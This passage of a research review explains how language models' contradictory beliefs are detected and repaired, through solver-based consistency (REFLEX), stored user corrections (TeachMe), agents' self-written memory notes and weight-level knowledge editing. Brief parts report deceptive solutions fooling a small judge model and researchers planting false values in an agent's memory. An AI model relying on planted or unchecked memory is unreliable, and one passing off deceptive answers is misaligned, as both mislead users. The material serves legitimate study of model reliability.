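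REFLEX does not apply the negation rule to a pair of statements if their scores differ by 0.3 or less, an exception the spider example leaves out. This means REFLEX does not force a choice between a statement and its negation when the model scores them about equally.

### More consistent, about as accurate

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of science questions. They compared it with the same model without REFLEX, which chose the option it scored as most likely to be true.

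| Questions | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339) | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA (500) | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. It led to about two more right answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OpenBookQA and two fewer on QuaRTz. The researchers claim only that REFLEX made the beliefs more consistent without harming accuracy, and these results support that.

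Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.8% on the EntailmentBank questions used to tune the system's settings. Most of this gain disappeared on new questions, so the settings probably fitted the tuning questions too closely.

The researchers also used the tuning questions to test which rules mattered. They hid one kind of rule at a time from the solver and measured consistency on the original graph. The model's own beliefs were 87.5% consistent, and the full system reached 96.1%. Consistency was 95.8% without the multiple-choice rule, 93.8% without the entailment rules and 90.4% without the negation rules. The rules relating statements to their negations therefore mattered most, and most of the improvement remained without the entailment rules, which connect premises to an answer.

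### Where the repairs failed

Kassner and colleagues read 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX had answered wrongly. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked an important rule, which changing labels could not supply. For example, when asked which organ a human can't survive losing, REFLEX chose a lung over the liver because the graph did not include the fact that a person with two lungs can live without one.

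In another 30% or so, the solver failed to correct a false belief, either because the model was too confident in it or because the graph contained too little evidence against it. In one case, the model had correctly rejected the claim that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water. But it strongly believed that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The solver made the three beliefs consistent by accepting the false conclusion.

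Bad rules accounted for about 10% of the failures. One was that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. Another 10% involved ambiguous statements. REFLEX rejected mountain glaciers as a source that "could always provide freshwater" because the glaciers will not always exist, a reasonable reading but not the intended one. In a further 10%, more than one option was defensible. For example, a beach ball can be filled with oxygen or water, and REFLEX found valid arguments for both.

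Only the last two groups are due to the questions themselves. In most of the others, REFLEX lacked information or relied on something false, so a better solver would not have helped.

### How a system can score well by believing less

The consistency measure used for both BeliefBank and REFLEX can be written as

consistency = 1 − (rules with believed premises and a rejected conclusion) ÷ (rules with believed premises)

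The score excludes any rule with a premise the system rejects. A system can therefore fix a violation of a rule by accepting the rule's conclusion or rejecting one of its premises, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose a model believes that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity, but denies that a suit of armor conducts electricity. Accepting the conclusion would fix the mistake. Rejecting "metals conduct electricity" would add a second mistake, but consistency would rise because the broken rule would no longer apply. If a model breaks two of ten applicable rules, its consistency is 80%. If it then rejects one premise of each broken rule, only the eight unbroken rules still apply and its consistency is 100%, provided those premises appear in no other rule.

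A system that rejected everything would never break a rule of the form "if X is a dog, X has a tail". BeliefBank discourages this with rules in the reverse direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …", so that rejecting "X is a dog" can also break a rule. REFLEX's negation rules serve a similar purpose by pairing each statement with its negation, since one of the two should be true. But REFLEX can still reject the true statement and accept its negation. Kassner and colleagues don't report how many of its repairs did this.

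### Why consistency rose without accuracy

True statements can't contradict each other, so a set of true beliefs is always consistent, but a consistent set can contain false beliefs. There are four ways to label a statement and its negation as true or false, of which two are consistent and only one is correct. Ten unrelated statements and their negations have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent labellings, only one of which is entirely correct. Rules that link the statements reduce the number of consistent labellings, but inaccurate rules can eliminate the correct one.

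REFLEX chooses among these labellings using only the model's own confidences and rules. The model had already chosen its answer by confidence before the repair, so a repair that only rejects the less confident of two contradictory statements usually makes the graph more consistent without changing the answer. In the first spider example, comparing the two confidences directly would have given the same result as the solver.

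The answer can change if other beliefs in the graph support a different option. But these beliefs come from the same model, so they sometimes correct a wrong answer, as with the ice, and sometimes replace a right one, as with the river delta. In REFLEX's tests, the corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. Most of the graph consists of supporting statements and their negations, so a repair can remove many conflicts among them without changing which option is chosen.

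BeliefBank was different because its rules came from outside the model. Those rules excluded many sets of beliefs that were consistent by Macaw's own standards but false.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) show the same problem with maps in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They asked models which of two American states lies further east or further north, for every pair of states. A program then found an ordering that conflicted with few of a model's answers, reversed the answers that didn't fit, and drew a map from the result. Every repaired map was therefore free of contradictions. GPT-4o's resembled the United States, but the one from Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, looked almost random. Repair worked when most of the original answers were right. The researchers give a more extreme example of answers that are consistent but false, in which every country lies at the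 North Pole and covers exactly one square metre.

### Contradictions in newer models

The belief graphs for REFLEX came from a small model by today's standards, and larger models contradict themselves less on many simple tests. Lin and colleagues measured how often models' comparisons of dates failed to fit a single order, and found that no model was fully consistent. On their scale, a score of 10% means that about 5% of a model's answers would have to change to make them consistent. Models with 7 to 16 billion weights scored between 23% and 84%, DeepSeek-R1 between 1% and 10%, and OpenAI's o4-mini between 4% and 15%.

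*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compared 26 models by rewording questions without changing their meaning and measuring how much the answers varied. On a set of high-school statistics questions, newer models were generally more consistent.

Language models are still less consistent on harder logical forms. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) presented the same logical problem in equivalent forms. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of the problems in propositional logic (which concerns words such as "and", "or" and "not") but on only 50% of those with nested negations, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". Prompting for a chain of thought made little difference.

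A model's probabilities can also contradict each other. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 30%, and the chance that a train is late at 50% if it rains and 10% if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, it should then put the overall chance of a late train at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. Any other figure conflicts with its other estimates. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models against this law and found that their adherence to it varied about 4.5-fold. Longer reasoning was not associated with fewer persistent violations.

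### Repair in newer models

Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with newer and larger models but had not tested it on them. The closest recent experiment is by Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They gave models short case files, for instance about scheduling or access control, and asked roughly five related questions about each. The model had to decide whether the file implied each statement, contradicted it or left it open.

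A language model translated the answers into formulas, and a solver checked whether they could all be true together with the case file. If not, the solver identified a small group of conflicting answers and the model revised them, preferring to change as few earlier answers as possible. If two attempts failed, the program changed the current answer to "unknown".

| Model and method | Files with consistent answers | Accuracy |
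|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answers | 56% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, chain of thought | 60% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1, majority of 20 attempts | 63% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1, solver and repair | 94% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b, direct answers | 52% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b, chain of thought | 56% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b, majority of 20 attempts | 60% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b, solver and repair | 92% | 83% |

Repair again improved consistency far more than accuracy. Accuracy was five percentage points higher than with direct answers, but chain of thought without a solver achieved most of that gain. A majority vote over 20 attempts was slightly more accurate than repair but left more than a third of the files inconsistent.

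A solver can detect an error only if it causes a conflict. If the file entails a statement but the model answers that the file contradicts it, the solver will find a conflict. If the file leaves a statement open and the model answers that it follows, there may be no conflict. Answering "unknown" never causes one, because it commits the model to neither the statement nor its negation. So if the translations are right, every error that remains in a consistent file involves "unknown", either as the model's answer or as the correct one. A model could be consistent by answering "unknown" to everything, but Salla and colleagues report that the share of such answers stayed at 16% to 19%, so the models did not become consistent this way.

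The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because elsewhere the same paper reports DeepSeek-R1's accuracy before repair as 68%, not 80%, and the share of its files that are consistent as 62%, not 56%. The researchers don't explain the difference, though the pattern is similar in both sets of results. The task is also easier than REFLEX's, because the premises in the case file are stipulated to be true, while those in REFLEX may be false.

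Consistency can improve accuracy when it supplies an answer the model failed to give. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) links each statement to its negation while the model is answering. If the model answers "unknown" for a statement but correctly judges its negation false, the statement must be true. The method improved the results of both models tested on FOLIO, a set of logic questions, mainly by replacing unnecessary "unknown" answers. The paper cautions that a system can satisfy such a rule and still be wrong.

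REFLEX's main result, that a solver can remove most contradictions but improves accuracy much less, therefore seems to hold for newer models, at least when the premises are given. It is still unknown whether it also holds for large belief graphs built from a current model's own beliefs.

### Coherence as a sign of truth

Some researchers are more optimistic about coherence. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) had a small model (0.6 billion weights) score solutions written by GPT-5. When the model judged each solution directly, deceptive solutions fooled it. When the researchers instead used it to measure how well the solutions fitted together, honest solutions scored higher than deceptive ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) goes further and trains a model on its own labels after removing inconsistencies among them.

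The argument for repairing contradictions is that there are many ways to be wrong, so errors often conflict with one another while truths don't. This assumes that the errors are unrelated. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained very small models on data in which half the examples were wrong. When all the errors followed a single false rule, the models preferred the correct answer to the wrong one only 47% of the time, which is about chance. When the errors followed ten different rules, they preferred the correct answer 90% of the time. Even then, the models did not favour the correct answer over all the wrong answers taken together.

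These results fit what happened in REFLEX. An isolated mistake usually conflicts with something else the model believes, so a solver can often remove it. But a mistake the model makes consistently, such as a general misconception about reservoirs, produces several false beliefs that support one another, and a solver may reject a true belief because it conflicts with them.

Contradictions are still useful for finding errors. In *Latent Coherence*, probability judgments that remained incoherent were more likely to be wrong. REFLEX also found a real conflict in the river delta example, but then made the wrong repair. A person who saw the three conflicting beliefs could have looked up whether reservoirs always hold fresh water and corrected the belief that caused the error.

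## Storing corrections outside the model

Once a person has corrected a model's belief, the simplest way to make the correction last is to store it as text and show it to the model with related questions, as TeachMe does.

### Teaching TeachMe about a penny

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built TeachMe on Entailer, so each answer comes with a short argument that users can correct. In their main example, a user asked whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answered yes, with the argument that magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user disagreed and added the missing fact that a penny is made of copper.

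TeachMe used this fact in its second attempt but still answered yes, this time because it believed that a magnet can attract copper. When the user marked this second belief as false, TeachMe stored the opposite statement, "A magnet cannot attract copper", and changed its answer to no.

Both facts stayed in TeachMe's memory, a list of plain English sentences. When the user later asked about a copper pan, the search program found the sentence about magnets and copper, and TeachMe answered correctly on the first attempt.

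Users can also reject a reasoning step. When one user asked how migrating animals find locations, TeachMe chose GPS satellites, because migrating animals need to find locations and GPS satellites can help find locations. Both premises are true, so the user marked the reasoning as bad instead of a premise, and TeachMe had to look for another argument.

The search program ranks the stored sentences by the words they share with the question and passes up to five to the model. For each one, TeachMe also makes the model write an argument that begins with it, to ensure that it is tried. Entailer still checks every argument as usual, and one built on a stored correction may still be rejected in favor of another.

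TeachMe stores what users enter without checking it against any other source. British pennies made since 1992 are copper-coated steel and stick to a magnet, so a British user could reasonably enter the opposite of what the first user taught. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues expect such conflicts as more people add facts, and TeachMe has no way to resolve them.

### Does a correction help with new questions?

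Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first used a simulated teacher, a program that went through 4,957 OBQA questions. Whenever TeachMe gave a wrong answer, the program stored the most important fact from the official explanation. Accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%, and the same procedure raised accuracy on QuaRTz from 73.6% to 75.9%. Both results are only 1.8 points better than the model's accuracy when it answered directly, without any argument or memory.

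The net gain on OBQA was 22 questions, but the researchers counted 74 answers that went from wrong to right. If both figures come from the same runs, another 52 must have gone from right to wrong.

Some answers also became right by luck. The researchers read 50 of the corrected answers and found good reasons behind about three quarters of them. In the rest, the search had returned an irrelevant fact that shared a word with the question. For example, one argument that dunes can be made of the same thing as castles included the premise that some birds live in forests.

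The researchers then had eight colleagues teach TeachMe in person. They chose 31 OBQA questions that depended on five key facts and that TeachMe struggled with, getting 20 wrong. Each colleague spent an average of 19 minutes correcting TeachMe on five of the questions, one for each fact. On the other 26, which the colleagues did not see, TeachMe's accuracy rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight colleagues, 41 answers went from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong.

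One of the seven was about which animal breathes with gills. Before teaching, TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon. After teaching, the search returned "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate", which a user had entered for a different question. The fact is irrelevant to gills, but it shifted the scores just enough that TeachMe chose penguins instead.

The experiments show that a fact taught for one question can help with another question that needs the same fact. The 17-point gain does not estimate how much 19 minutes of teaching would help with ordinary questions, because the researchers picked subjects on which TeachMe was weak and the test questions depended on the same five facts as the teaching questions. For the simulated teacher, the researchers re-split QuaRTz so that the teaching and test sets would again overlap.

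In every TeachMe experiment, a person or a program with the official answers noticed the mistake and supplied the missing fact, so the results don't show that TeachMe can correct itself.

### Why stored facts often failed to help

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong after the simulated teaching.

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The memory held the right fact, but the search missed it | 54% |
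| The memory did not hold the right fact | 24% |
| The model had the fact but argued badly | 12% |
| The model wrote a good argument, but a wrong answer scored higher | 10% |

TeachMe's biggest weakness was that it searched its memory by shared words. In one question, it had to pick the warm-blooded animal from four options. The right answer was a skunk, and the memory contained the fact that mammals are warm-blooded. But "skunk" and "mammal" are different words, so the search didn't rank this fact higher, and TeachMe chose a toad. In a separate test, the fact needed to answer a question was among the top five results only 51% of the time, and among the top ten 59% of the time.

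A larger memory can be harder to search because it contains more irrelevant sentences that share words with a question. When the researchers added feedback in stages, accuracy generally rose but dropped at one point. They did not test more than about 2,000 facts.

In the last group of failures, the search retrieved a relevant fact from memory, but the model's own belief overrode it. For a question about what a plant needs in order to benefit from rain, the search returned the fact that xylem carries water from a plant's roots to its leaves. The model built a sound argument on this fact but, when checking the premises, gave the fact a score of only 0.045 out of 1, so TeachMe chose dirt instead of xylem.

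### When a correction conflicts with what a model has learned

A correction stored outside the model is useful only if the model follows it over conflicting facts it has learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict, between supplied text and learned facts, from contradictions among several supplied texts or among the model's own beliefs.

A stored correction often fails when it conflicts with what the model has learned. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models frequently favour their learned knowledge, although the effect of such a conflict depends on what the task requires. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a pattern in which models rely on learned knowledge for well-known facts and on the supplied text when they are less confident. This is bad for repairing errors, since a false belief held with high confidence most needs correcting.

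A model that always followed the supplied text would give a false answer whenever a note was false. Retrieved text can already override a model's correct knowledge. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) criticises existing remedies for favouring one source or the other instead of weighing them case by case.

### Does a model draw the consequences?

A model may incorporate a new fact and still keep a conclusion that the fact undermines. In the standard example, a person reasonably concludes that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird and birds usually fly. On learning that Tweety is a penguin, the person withdraws this conclusion but still believes both premises.

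Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested whether about 30 models revise their conclusions appropriately when given new information. In one question, the model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one, which implies that she will study late. The model then reads that she will study late in the library if the library stays open. Most people withdraw the conclusion at this point, because the library might close. They keep the conclusion when the added premise is instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read.

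Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on questions where it should withdraw the conclusion and its accuracy on questions where it should keep it. The best models scored about 50%, which a model could also get by never withdrawing a conclusion. Models that did well on one kind of question usually did badly on the other, and chain-of-thought prompting made little difference.

Part of this failure may be a matter of interpretation. In formal logic, the sentence about opening hours changes nothing, because the first two premises still entail that she will study late, and the question asks what "necessarily" follows. Wilie and colleagues treated the human annotators' majority answer as correct, so a model that applied strict logic would be marked wrong.

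A newer test, described in *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), removes much of this ambiguity. The researchers gave models general rules that allow exceptions, revealed further facts one at a time, and had a program calculate the right answer after each fact. They used invented words such as "Kitylu" so the models couldn't rely on learned facts.

On questions about default rules, GPT-5.1, run without a reasoning mode, answered correctly about 97% of the time when a new fact supported its earlier "yes", but only 3.5% of the time when the fact overturned it. For Qwen3-32B, the accuracy gap between these two cases was 67 percentage points without extended reasoning and less than one point with it. But GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, also had a 67-point gap. On questions about properties that pass from a class to its members, GPT-5-mini's gap disappeared and GPT-5.1's shrank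 to 25 points, so the difficulty depends heavily on the type of question.

Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the facts that overturned the conclusion as weakening it, but correctly changed its answer for only 20.3% of them. The researchers conclude that such models understand the new fact but fail to revise their answers. The models may instead have taken "weakening" to mean that the conclusion was less certain but still held. Qwen3-32B's accuracy in labelling these facts also fell from 80% to 41% when it had to label them before answering.

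When models report a degree of belief instead of a yes or no, they tend to revise it in the right direction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) presented models with results for and against scientific hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that a drug increases the activity of a gene. On average, every model became more confident after supporting evidence and less confident after opposing evidence, but the size of the change varied greatly between models.

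An ordinary chatbot with a list of stored facts depends more on this ability than TeachMe, whose program compares the arguments again for each question.

### Agents that write their own notes

In many current systems, there is no teacher, and an agent, here a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, stores lessons from its own attempts and reads them before the next task. This is closer to self-correction, but the agent often learns only whether an attempt succeeded, so the lesson it stores is a guess about which action made the difference. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that treat their stored notes as accurate without checking them.

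*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that stored the rule that a task is complete once an object is next to a lit lamp. The record of the attempt that led to the rule contradicts it. The agent then followed the rule and failed a task that it could complete without any notes.

The researchers collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had completed in all three attempts without memory. Another language model, acting as judge, traced 52% of the failures to a note that the agent had followed. The note was wrong in 20% of all failures, and in the rest of that 52% the agent had misused a valid note or overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to the memory in the remaining 48%.

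Wrong notes can also be hard to remove. In a small experiment in *MemDoctor* (2026), with one model and 20 scenes, researchers planted wrong values in the memory, and 80% of them were still there at the end of the dialogue. The planted values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. Without feedback, the model found no error in two thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to how it had answered, because the record appeared to support the answer. As with the six-legged rabbit, the reasoning step was valid but the premise was false.

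Even deleting a wrong rule may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the agent may derive the rule again from the remaining records of tasks performed under it. In most of their tests, rules with a harmful-looking ancestor were more often harmful-looking themselves, but this correlation doesn't prove that one rule produced the other. Errors can also spread without rules, since agents tend to imitate stored attempts. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's performance dropped quickly when researchers added errors to its initial memory.

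A model's notes can become faulty even if every experience they draw on is sound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave it the correct solutions one by one and had it update its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting seems to have caused the drop.

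The fall from 100% exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved. They also ran ten repeats on 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. Average accuracy on these puzzles fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

In another test, agents based on newer models could inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table gives their accuracy.

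| Model | Without memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the best result is normal, since the highest of several measurements is usually partly luck. But two of the four models ended up worse than without memory, and only Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain.

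Good lessons can still help a lot. Wang and colleagues gave an agent lessons that another model had written for 30 tasks. The agent completed 23% of the tasks without lessons, 40% with useful ones and 20% with wrong ones. The drop with wrong lessons amounts to about one task.

One remedy is to store the original records instead of the lessons drawn from them. In Wang and colleagues' system, the agent uses records of earlier attempts to write new advice for each task, then discards the advice afterwards. In all four comparisons, its success rate was 3 to 28 percentage points higher than when it stored the advice. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that agents did about twice as well when they could keep raw records as when they had to turn every experience into a lesson.

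Lee and colleagues keep the lessons but link each one to the record behind it, so that the agent can check a doubtful lesson. Average performance was 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the links. Of the tasks it normally solved without memory, the agent failed 6.5% when it had only the lessons and 4.5% when it could also read the records. It failed 9.7% when it repeated those tasks without memory, so many of the failures that seem to come from memory may be ordinary variation between attempts.

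When the agent opened a record, it revised a lesson in about a quarter of cases. No person pointed out the mistake, but the record contains information the model did not generate, namely the environment's responses to the agent's actions.

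## Changing the model's weights so that a correction reaches its consequences

If developers change a model's weights instead of storing a correction as text, the model can give the corrected answer with nothing added to the prompt. Changing the other answers that depend on the corrected one is much harder.

Suppose a model has learned that Elena works at the Louvre in Paris, and a developer changes this so that she works at the Prado in Madrid. (Elena is invented.)

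| Question | Old answer | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|
| In which city does Elena work? | Paris | Yes, to Madrid |
| Where does Marco's sister Elena work? | The Louvre | Yes, to the Prado |
| Is Elena on the Prado's staff? | No | Yes, to "yes" |
| When was Elena born? | 1985 | No |
| In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | No |
| In which city does Elena live? | Paris | Probably |

Elena's date of birth and the location of the Louvre don't depend on her new job. Her home is a harder case because most people live near their work, but the new job doesn't entail that she has moved.

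### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing is a targeted change to the weights that store a fact. Researchers usually write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Elena, employer, Louvre), and the edit replaces the object.

ROME, a well-known editing method from 2022, relies on evidence that some layers of a model work like a lookup table, in which the subject calls up stored facts. It changes one table of weights *W* in such a layer to

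*W*′ = *W* + *u* *v*ᵀ

Here *v* is a list of numbers that responds to the subject, Elena, and *u* is a list that pushes the output towards the new object, the Prado. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a more local change.

The formula suggests why a correction may not reach its consequences. For example, a question about who works at the Prado doesn't start from Elena, so it may never trigger the change.

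### Testing the ripples

Researchers used to test mainly whether an edited model gave the new answer, also gave it when they reworded the question, and still answered unrelated questions as before. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, added the consequences. Their collection, RippleEdits, has six tests, which the example of Elena can illustrate:

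- Logical generalization: the model applies rules about relations, so the Prado's staff now includes Elena.
- Compositionality I: the model combines the new fact with facts about the new object, so Elena works in Madrid.
- Compositionality II: the model reaches the new fact from another subject, so Marco's sister works at the Prado.
- Subject aliasing: the model gives the new answer when the question uses Elena's full name.
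- Preservation: if Elena takes a second job, the model still knows about the first.
- Relation specificity: the model still knows Elena's date of birth.

The researchers built 2,000 edits from facts that had recently entered Wikidata, a public database, and 2,000 from deliberately false statements. The edits averaged about 19 to 27 questions each. The researchers scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer itself, and used only questions for which the model had known the original facts.

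Even so, the editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% across the tests, depending on the model. The table shows results from four of the tests for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

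The last column is the most worrying. It covers facts about the subject that the model got right before the edit and that should not have changed. On average, the model lost more than 60% of them. The edits therefore failed to reach the consequences and also damaged other facts about the same subject.

Models had little trouble with aliases, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. Larger models did better overall. Logical generalization was much harder for popular subjects. With ROME, GPT-J (6 billion weights) scored 53.8% on randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

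The researchers also read 200 wrong answers that LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, gave after ROME edits. The model gave its old answer in 20.5% of them, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. Most failures thus involved damage to the model's knowledge rather than an edit that had no effect.

A much simpler method did better than all three. The researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". For LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. For GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, the difference was more than 10 points.

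This result favours corrections stored as text, but each prompt already contained the one relevant fact. Finding that fact is the hardest part of using stored corrections, and TeachMe, which had to search for it, often missed it. Even with the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 scored only 31% to 69% on logical generalization, partly because it often declined to answer.

### What later work found

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the unwanted changes mainly to how models represent facts. A model may represent two facts close together even though people see no connection between them, so editing one can disturb the other. If this is right, an edit damages facts that the model represents near the edited one, and these only partly overlap with the facts people would consider logically related to it.

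More recent methods directly address the consequences of an edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites ChainEdit, which uses chains of logical rules to carry an edit to related facts. The paper also cites research on how editing harms a model's general abilities.

A method can make more edits succeed without making the model better at inferring what follows from them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests models that fill in hidden words in varying order instead of writing from left to right. Adding a correction for half-finished text made many more edits succeed. But on the edits that succeeded both with and without it, the logical generalization score stayed at 33% for one model (nine edits) and 50% for the other (eight edits), which is weak evidence because the samples are so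 small.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses four of the six RippleEdits tests and omits the most relevant one, logical generalization. Its results therefore can't show whether edits are now consistent with rules such as "if X is Y's sibling, Y is X's sibling".

### When an edit has no single right outcome

All these tests require knowing which answers should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the correct set of changes is often undefined. Philosophers have long studied how a rational person should revise beliefs without agreeing on a complete answer, and editing methods face the same problem.

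The consequences of a new fact can be hard to determine because the fact may be consistent with several possible worlds. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it treats Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the edit doesn't specify which. Many edits that only deny something have the same problem. If an edit states only that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address remains unknown.

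Another difficulty is that the right conclusion depends on what else the model believes, and how firmly. Hase and colleagues use a standard method from probability theory to define the ideal response, and Elena's job can show how it works. Assume that she can work only at the Louvre or the Prado, and start with one imaginary observation for each. If *a* sentences in the training data place her at the Louvre and *b* sentences place her at the Prado, then

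P(Prado) = (1 + *b*) ÷ (2 + *a* + *b*)

New evidence equivalent to 100 sentences for the Prado should raise the model's probability for the Prado to 101/111, or 91%, if the model had seen 9 sentences for the Louvre. If it had seen 99, the same evidence should raise the probability only to 101/201, or about 50%.

The uncertainty carries over to the consequences. Suppose 98% of the Prado's staff and 2% of the Louvre's live in Spain. The probability that Elena lives in Spain is then

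P(Spain) = 0.98 × P(Prado) + 0.02 × P(Louvre)

This gives about 89% for the model with the weak earlier belief and 50% for the model with the firm one. Someone who marked "Elena lives in Spain" as the one right answer would be unfair to the second model. (All these figures are invented.)

It is also unclear whether a model's confidence is in the probabilities it assigns or in what it says. A model that is 80% sure of the title of Beyoncé's latest album could give the title a probability of 0.8, or it could almost always produce the title followed by the words "I am 80% sure". An edit that changes the probability may leave the stated confidence unchanged.

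Hase and colleagues also question whether models have learned how to revise beliefs at all, since training them to predict text from a fixed collection does little to teach this. A few more training steps on "Elena works at the Prado" are the same kind of training, so it would be surprising if they produced a rational revision. Experiments that the paper cites provide some evidence against this doubt, because models sometimes learned more from sources that had proved informative.

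These objections limit what a test can fairly require. The failures that Cohen and colleagues found still count, because most of the RippleEdits questions have clear answers. For example, changing Elena's employer should not change her date of birth, regardless of the model's other beliefs.

Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the ideal answer is known even for uncertain consequences. They generated artificial sentences from Wikidata facts, with dependencies they chose. For example, a person's place of study made certain occupations more likely. They trained a small model of 83 million weights on the sentences, edited it, and compared its probabilities with the ideal ones.

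The edits themselves succeeded 100% of the time. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question about the same subject, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. One edit changed the model's answer about where Grace Stone Coates had studied. Its answer about her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. The model did not even accept the statement that the new sentence "is true".

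Accuracy on other subjects barely changed, falling from 92% to 91%. The 1% result, however, comes from a tiny model that had memorized its data without learning what words such as "not" mean. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

Their criticism of existing tests matters more for self-correction. Nearly all editing experiments replace a true statement with a false one, as half of the edits in RippleEdits do. Earlier research they cite found it easier to insert falsehoods than to correct a model's mistakes. A method that can insert the claim that the Louvre is in Rome may therefore be worse at removing a real misconception.

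### Training on the consequences too

An editing method changes one answer but doesn't ensure that the answers that depend on it change too. The alternative is to work out the correction's consequences first and train the model on them as well.

In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) observe that models are often better at judging how statements are related than whether each one is true. A model may not know how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but can work it out once the prompt mentions that he lived from 1889 to 1977. Deductive Closure Training (DCT) uses this ability to have the model produce its own training data.

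DCT begins with a seed statement from a trusted source or from the model. The model writes several statements that the seed implies and several that contradict it. In an optional check, the model judges whether each statement really is an implication or a contradiction, and the program discards the doubtful ones.

Next, the model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The program considers every way of labelling the statements true or false and rules out the inconsistent ones. If the seed is true, all its implications must be true and all its contradictions false. From the consistent labellings, it chooses the one with the highest product of probabilities.

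Suppose the seed is "spiders give live birth", which the model rates at 0.6. It rates the implication "baby spiders do not hatch from eggs" at 0.3 and the contradiction "spiders lay eggs" at 0.9. (The ratings are invented.) The table shows the best consistent labelling if the seed is true and the best one if it is false:

| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018 |
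| False | False | True | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252 |

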